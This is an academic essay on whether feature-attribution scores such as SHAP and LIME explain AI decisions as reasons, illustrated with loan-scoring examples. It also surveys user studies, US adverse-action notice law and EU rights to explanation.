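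The premises about interpretation are easier to test. If we asked the officer why high debt matters, she might say that people with high debts often fail to repay and the bank wants its money back. A score of −0.3 for debt doesn't explain why debt matters.

The best response is probably to take the missing concerns from the model's task. Zerilli suggests attributing to the model whatever beliefs and desires would make sense for a person doing the same job. He admits that a risk tool's goal can look trivial because, unlike a thermostat, the tool doesn't keep anything in a certain state and simply reproduces the responses it has learned. But even a trivial goal helps explain why a feature counts. If the goal is to predict default, debt counts because people with high debts defaulted more often in the past, which anyone with the bank's records can check.

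This works for debt but not for every feature. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, a large breakfast gets a negative score because it explains part of a high glucose reading. Answering in the same way would mean saying that people who eat large breakfasts are less likely to have diabetes, which is false in that example. To give the correct answer, someone has to know how breakfast affects glucose, and the score doesn't contain that information. Graff's last premise is therefore convincing about importance scores on their own, but less convincing about a simple model used by someone who understands its task and its data.

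The dispute continued at *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, a workshop at Utrecht University in March 2026. The programme includes a talk by Eva Schmidt, one of Baum's co-authors, in which she argues that explanations in terms of a system's practical reasons can truly describe what drives its outputs and are not just convenient fictions. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues base their argument on how useful these systems are to the people who rely on them.

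The 2022 paper suggests one way to complete that argument. A system that gives good recommendations in many different situations is unlikely to be doing so by luck, so it must be responding to the facts that make those recommendations good. This inference seems right, and its conclusion is more than a convenient fiction. But a good thermometer also responds reliably to the facts, so the argument still needs an account of what turns a reliable response into acting for a reason.

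*Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff's doctoral thesis from the same month, draws on Wittgenstein to suggest that current AI systems don't have moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life". This would apply even to a system that could defend its decisions fluently. The argument against treating a loan model's scores as reasons doesn't depend on this broader claim.

### Reasons as commitments

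Zerilli's comparison with people has another weakness. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls the comparison the "equal opacity argument", because it assumes that people's decisions are as opaque as a model's. Its supporters often cite an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked the participants to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

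Peters accepts that people are often wrong about why they acted, but argues that giving a reason can also affect what they do next. An officer who tells an applicant "I refused you because of your debt" has made a commitment. If the next applicant has the same debt, the officer is under some pressure to refuse again or explain the difference. The explanation may have described the earlier decision poorly, but it can become a better guide to later ones because the officer tries to act consistently with it. Peters calls this the regulative function of giving reasons.

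A SHAP score for debt has no such effect. Calculating it doesn't change how the model will treat the next applicant. Peters worries that people may not notice this and may trust such explanations too much, because they are used to reasons that commit the person who gives them.

How much this matters depends on how far people actually regulate themselves. An officer who never sees the applicant again could easily forget the explanation. A fixed model is also more consistent than an officer, because it always gives the same output for the same input. But an applicant who has only the scores can't use that consistency to work out how the model would treat a different application.

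A bank could also make the commitment on the model's behalf. It could publish a rule about how much debt is acceptable, test the model against it and correct any decision that breaks the rule. Peters's claim allows for this because it only compares one person with one system. The bank would then do the regulating, and its staff would have to decide which explanations to stand behind, because the scores alone don't show which of the model's tendencies are worth keeping.

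The explanations a language model writes become part of the text it uses to produce later answers, so they can influence what it says in the rest of a conversation. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, uses a stricter standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Giving a reason means taking on commitments, and a speaker whose commitments conflict has to repair or withdraw them. Attribution scores for a single response can't show whether a language model meets that standard, because it depends on the model's behaviour over a whole conversation.

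### Mathematical explanations and idealisations

If scores aren't reasons, Graff would treat them as causal explanations. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman proposes that they are mathematical explanations instead. Under the AND rule, for example, an applicant with a guarantor but no steady income gets an output of 0 because 0 × 1 = 0. This doesn't depend on one event causing another, just as no event makes it impossible to divide 23 people into pairs.

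The mathematical reading fits Shapley values well. They depend on averages over inputs that nobody entered when the bank refused the applicant, so it would be odd to treat those averages as causes of the refusal. Janzing and colleagues instead treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, which is also reasonable, because the computer produces a different result if a clerk types in a lower debt. The two readings are compatible, because typing the number is an event and the function determines how it affects the output.

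The mathematical reading has the advantage of discouraging people from mistaking facts about a function for facts about borrowers. But because multiplication involves no motive, this reading doesn't support the view that scores are motivating reasons.

The word "reason" can also be used without assuming an agent. Smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire, whatever anyone's motives are. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) calculate a "reasons vector" for each neuron in a network, which measures how strongly the neuron supports a proposition, such as that an image shows the digit 2. This looks more like evidence for a conclusion than a consideration the network acted on, so Graff's objections don't apply in the same way.

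A different objection is that many explanations are false. LIME fits a linear model to approximate a network that isn't linear. Peters quotes Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the original model, which would make the explanation unnecessary. A simpler model must therefore be wrong somewhere.

The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that explanation models can be useful idealisations. Physicists learn a lot from models without friction, although every real surface has some. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends a similar view, provided that explanations are presented as approximations and researchers test them rigorously.

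These conditions matter because an idealisation is useful only if what it leaves out is irrelevant to the question. LIME with equal weights, for example, gives the same coefficients for the OR rule and the AND rule. Those coefficients summarise average effects reasonably well, but they omit what an applicant needs to know if she is about to lose her guarantor. A physicist usually knows when friction is too large to ignore, but a list of scores rarely comes with a warning that it leaves out something important. The explanation cards of Günther and colleagues are one attempt to provide that warning.

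### Do reasons add up?

Even if a model has something like reasons, a list of scores may describe them badly, because each feature gets one number and the numbers are added up. Reasons often don't combine that way. A friend's recommendation is normally a reason to go to a restaurant, but not if the friend owns it. Holism about reasons is the philosophical view that a consideration's force can depend on other considerations.

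Under the AND rule, a steady income does nothing for an applicant without a guarantor, so in the terms of Baum and colleagues, each feature enables the other to count. Yet when the reference is an applicant with neither feature, the Shapley values are 1/2 each, which looks like two equally strong reasons that together were enough. The OR rule gives the same scores, although there each feature makes the other unnecessary.

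A feature's score can even have the opposite sign to the feature's effect on its own. Baum and colleagues describe a system that counts each of April's strengths in her favour but counts the combination against her, because people with all of them soon leave. Suppose that good grades and a foreign language each raise a rating by 1, but having both also subtracts 3. Relative to a reference candidate with neither, April's rating is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and each strength has a Shapley value of −1/2. Herbert would see that her good grades counted against her and might conclude that the system is faulty. The scores leave out the useful information that the system penalises only the combination.

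Another of their examples involves a disabler, a fact that stops another fact from counting. April went to Yale, but only after her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as a reason against hiring her and stops counting Yale in her favour. For example, Yale might add 1 to her rating unless there was a bribe, and a bribe might subtract 1. The table compares this system with a simpler one, where Yale always adds 1/2 and a bribe always subtracts 3/2.

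| Applicant | Bribe disables Yale | Yale and bribe simply add up |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Yale, no bribe | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bribe, no Yale | −1 | −3/2 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

For April, who has both, the Shapley values are 1/2 for Yale and −3/2 for the bribe in either system. Yale helps her in the simpler system, but in the other it makes no difference once there has been a bribe. Its score of 1/2 there comes from the hypothetical case without a bribe. Herbert can't tell from the scores which system he has. Baum and colleagues make a similar complaint about counterfactual explanations. Learning that April would have been recommended without the bribe doesn't reveal whether the bribe counted against her, disabled another reason or did both.

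One remedy is to report combinations as well as single features. Under AND, income and the guarantor would each get 0 and the pair would get 1. Under OR, each would get 1 and the pair would get −1. This distinguishes the two rules, but the number of possible combinations doubles with every added feature, so a readable explanation has to leave most of them out. Graff's thesis takes another approach, developing a formal model of moral reasoning that assigns numbers to both propositions and the rules of inference that connect them. The model can combine reasons and represent higher-order reasons, which are reasons about other reasons.

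Numbers for every combination of facts can reproduce a system's ratings, but they don't settle what role each fact plays. In the system where the bribe disables Yale, Yale gets 1, the bribe gets −1 and the pair gets −1. We can say that the bribe cancels the value of a Yale degree, but we could equally say that the degree keeps its full value and a successful bribe is twice as bad as a failed one. Both descriptions give the same ratings for all four applicants, so no method that only runs the model on different inputs can distinguish them.

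A human expert could tell Herbert which description was right. Baum and colleagues want an explanation of a system to likewise state which facts served as reasons and which as disablers. In a neural network, an engineer might find an internal step where information about the bribe blocks information about Yale. If there is no such step, there may be no fact about which description is correct, and Herbert would have to decide for himself how the bribe affects the value of the degree.

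## Feature scores as explanations for people: user studies and law

People use feature scores whether or not the scores count as reasons. A loan officer may use them to predict what a model will do or to catch its mistakes, and a refused applicant may use them to try to get the decision changed. Researchers have tested the first two uses in experiments. The third depends largely on what the law requires a lender to tell the applicant.

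### Do scores help people predict a model or catch its errors?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Students studied some inputs along with the model's outputs, then guessed its outputs for new inputs. Next they saw explanations for the inputs they had studied, and guessed again. The new inputs came without explanations, because those could have given away the answers. LIME raised the students' accuracy on census data by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, but had no clear effect on film reviews. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

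Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied the simplest feature scores, the coefficients of a linear model. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. Participants who saw the coefficients of a model with just two features were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. Seeing the coefficients made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

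Ribeiro and colleagues got a more encouraging result in the paper that introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no control group, so seeing the same photographs a second time may explain part of the change. The fault was also easy to recognise once LIME had highlighted the snow, because snow is obviously not part of the animal. A high score for debt would not give a loan officer such an obvious sign that something is wrong.

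### What American lenders must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and Regulation B sets out the details. According to the text quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, the reasons must be specific, and a lender can't just say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". According to a Senate report quoted in a court opinion on law.co, the requirement is meant to discourage discrimination, because lenders know they must explain themselves, and to show applicants where their credit falls short.

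In its official interpretation of the regulation (*Comment for 1002.9*), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) asks lenders for the principal reasons and advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But when a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan.

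That last rule favours interventional scores over conditional ones, which can credit a feature that the model ignores.

The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that lenders can't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying that their technology is too complicated to understand. A footnote added that explanation methods applied to a finished model only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

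The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with a later circular on the sample forms for refusal notices (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains in an article updated that month how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC (2025)). The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons.

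Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. In one of them, however, the bureau now holds that the Act doesn't cover "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group. A list of reasons that exposed such a practice would therefore be less useful to an applicant under this Act.

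Some states require more. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and offer a way to correct mistakes.

### Turning SHAP values into reasons

Suppose a lender adds up points for five factors and approves anyone with at least 200. An applicant gets 170. Because the score is a sum, the interventional SHAP value of each factor is her points for that factor minus the reference group's average. Under the official interpretation, the reference group can be either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

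| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | SHAP value | Average, barely approved | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 88 | −28 | 62 | −2 |
| Income | 35 | 60 | −25 | 38 | −3 |
| Debt | 30 | 40 | −10 | 55 | −25 |
| Time at address | 15 | 20 | −5 | 25 | −10 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 30 | 0 | 25 | +5 |
| Total | 170 | 238 | −68 | 205 | −35 |

To write the notice, the lender ranks the negative values and names the two largest. Her main reasons are payment history and income when she is compared with all applicants, but debt and time at address when she is compared with those who were barely approved. The two lists share no factors, although the scorecard, the applicant and the method are the same. Barely approved applicants also tend to have poor payment histories and modest incomes, so she hardly falls short of them on those factors. If the lender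 named four reasons, both notices would list the same four factors in a different order.

A notice listing "payment history, income" could easily mislead her. She might look for a better-paid job, but raising her income to the average for all applicants would bring her to only 195 points, and the lender would refuse her again. Because the notice didn't mention her debts, she might also assume they were acceptable. If the scorecard gives 70 points to people with no debt, paying hers off would bring her to 210 and get her the loan.

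The second notice is more useful to her because it mentions debt, but it doesn't say how much debt to pay off or how few points time at address could ever have earned her. If she decides to stay in her flat for another three years, she may gain those points without becoming any more likely to repay.

A scorecard is the easiest case for the two official methods, which date from 1982 and assume that each factor has its own score. In a more complex model, paying off a debt can change how much an applicant's income counts, so the SHAP values from one application may not hold for her next. Reg Report's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) quotes the bureau as saying that it may be uncertain how these methods apply to current AI models.

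### What European law asks for

European law requires lenders to give an explanation rather than a list of reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case began after an automated credit check, when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month.

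The Court ruled that the person had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from their personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient. The Court suggested it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

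A list of SHAP values doesn't contain the information the Court suggested. A lender who wants to provide it would do better to rerun the model with changed data, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise.

National courts had sometimes asked for less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian administrative court both accepted aggregate weights, which describe all cases together. These are global scores, but the applicant had asked about an individual, or local, decision. Accepting them is hard to reconcile with a ruling about how a company reached a specific result.

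For consumer loans, the most direct provision is now Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. It entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also express their point of view and ask for a review. These rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing. The GDPR's special protections cover only decisions based solely on such processing, although the Court held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

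If a decision made using the output of a listed high-risk system has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, Article 86 of the AI Act also gives them the right to ask about the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring. It is more likely to matter in areas such as hiring.

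The starting date for Article 86 is less clear than the others. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for those systems, so the postponement may not apply to it.

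In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether SHAP and other explanations of an automated credit decision satisfy these laws. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and State and colleagues could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The answer depended largely on whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights. The group was small and hand-picked, and there was no comparison group. The study therefore shows what some lawyers expect from an explanation but doesn't measure how well applicants would cope with one, though it is a bad sign for applicants if specialists in AI and law struggle.

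### Why an explanation may not overturn a refusal

An applicant who thinks the refusal was right may want to know what to change before applying again, which researchers call recourse. If she thinks it was wrong and wants to contest it, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations give her very little basis for doing so.

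Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x repays, and let τ be the threshold that the bank has chosen. By the bank's own standard, the correct decision is

approve if p(x) > τ, and refuse otherwise

The bank doesn't know p, so it estimates p by applying a model to whatever data it has on file. The applicant can challenge the refusal if it differs from the correct decision for her true features.

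Suppose a LIME explanation indicates to a loan applicant that asking for a larger loan would raise her chance of approval. She finds this absurd, and suppose she is right that larger loans are never safer. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if LIME's linear model fits the bank's model closely enough, the bank's model must give a wrong probability somewhere among applicants with features like hers. The error may not be in her own probability, and even if it is, it may not change the decision. If her true probability is 0.45 and the model gives 0.40, she is refused either way when the threshold is 0.60.

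Counterfactuals have a similar limit. If the bank would approve someone almost identical to her, and the two ought to get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude the same about Anchors, a method that searches for conditions sufficient for a prediction. They are more critical of a version of Shapley values that compares her with counterfactuals, because it relies on outputs far from her case and can't reliably show even that there is an error nearby.

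They propose three kinds of evidence instead. One is disagreement among equally good models. A bank could train 100 models with the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random seed. If 30 of them approve her and 70 refuse, then at least 30 are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. In general,

chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares

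This shows that luck played a part in the decision, but not that the 70 models are the wrong ones, so it seems a better argument for having a person review the case than for reversing the refusal.

An applicant has a stronger case against a refusal if the bank used wrong data. If the bank has recorded someone else's court judgment in her file, and the model approves her once the bank removes it, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. To find such errors, she needs to see her data and be able to run the model on a limited number of other inputs.

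The third kind of evidence is information the model never used, such as a signed contract for a new job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that with ideal models, using more features can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. Real models aren't ideal, and the bank usually has no model that includes the new fact, so in practice the applicant has to negotiate.

They argue that, on one possible reading, the GDPR already gives people a claim to all this evidence. They also concede that providing it could be expensive for banks and expose their trade secrets.

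Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are similarly pessimistic about a single counterfactual chosen by the bank. They propose letting applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. In the scorecard example, the applicant would have learned from one query that paying off her debts was enough.

### Justification instead of explanation

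Górski argues that technical explanations show how a system reached a decision, whereas an applicant needs a justification for it. Like Zerilli, he points out that nobody asks officials for a record of their brain activity. We ask a judge for a judgment that sets out the facts, the law and the steps between them. Philosophers of science make the same distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. In these terms, SHAP values belong to the context of discovery.

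Górski compares a bank that relies on a score to a court that relies on an expert witness. A Polish court may consult an expert, and it rarely departs from the expert's opinion, but it can't justify its judgment just by saying that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank shouldn't be able to justify a refusal just by citing a score. It should state the relevant facts about the applicant and the legal and contractual rules, and connect them in an argument that the applicant and a regulator can follow. Without such an argument, Górski calls the right to explanation a "regulatory fiction", because lenders can formally comply while telling applicants nothing they can use.

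Like any defence that cites only normative reasons, the justification may leave out what the model actually relied on. Górski suggests that language models might draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. This would make such omissions more likely unless the rules also check what the scoring model did.

American law takes the opposite position. It requires the bank to disclose the factors that the system actually scored, even if they make no sense to the applicant, but doesn't require the bank to defend them. An applicant would benefit from having both the factors, which show what the model relied on, and a justification of why the bank thinks relying on them was acceptable.

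### Is there a right to an explanation?

Lawyers and philosophers have argued separately about the right to an explanation. The legal dispute arose because the GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in a recital, which is part of the preamble rather than the operative text. Some scholars therefore read the GDPR as giving people only a limited right to be informed. Others held that the right to contest a decision would mean little without an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court largely settled the matter for decisions that the GDPR covers by finding a right to an explanation in the operative text.

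Philosophers disagree about whether a legal right to explanation is a good idea. Huang and Grote trace the defence of the right to Kate Vredenburgh, who bases it on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to contest decisions about them. Critics reply that the right would demand more openness from algorithms than anyone expects of companies or public offices. They also doubt that explanations would serve this purpose. Taylor argues that explanations may not identify what made the difference to a decision, and Grote and Paulo argue that most people lack the statistical training to use them. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to explanation. As summarised in MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they consider it often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, though they accept that explanations sometimes matter.

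These objections are stronger against a right to explanations of every kind than against a right to specific information. For example, an applicant doesn't need statistical training to see that the bank has her income wrong.

### The case for partial information

An explanation that can't overturn a refusal may still help someone find evidence to overturn it. Suppose a notice gives "income" as the main reason, and the applicant knows she earns far more than most people. She has good reason to suspect a mistake in her file. If she checks and finds that the bank left a zero off her income, she has one of Freiesleben and colleagues' three kinds of evidence. They also accept that errors nearby can be a starting point for a challenge, and Colorado's law would give her the data she needs for the next step.

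The notices can serve the Senate committee's other purpose, discouraging discrimination, even if an individual applicant doesn't understand them. Lenders have to examine their models to write them. An auditor who collects thousands of notices might also see that one postcode keeps appearing among the reasons, and then test the model directly. Slack and colleagues' experiments show that a dishonest lender could keep race out of the scores, so the absence of a suspicious pattern is little evidence that the lender is fair. But a suspicious pattern is worth investigating, as the highlighted snow was in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment.

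This defence works only if people treat the scores as leads to investigate. In the scorecard example, the applicant mistakenly treated two named factors as a complete account of what kept her from getting the loan. A lender could prevent that mistake by adding one sentence to the notice, saying which reference group it used and that paying off her debts would have been enough to get the loan.
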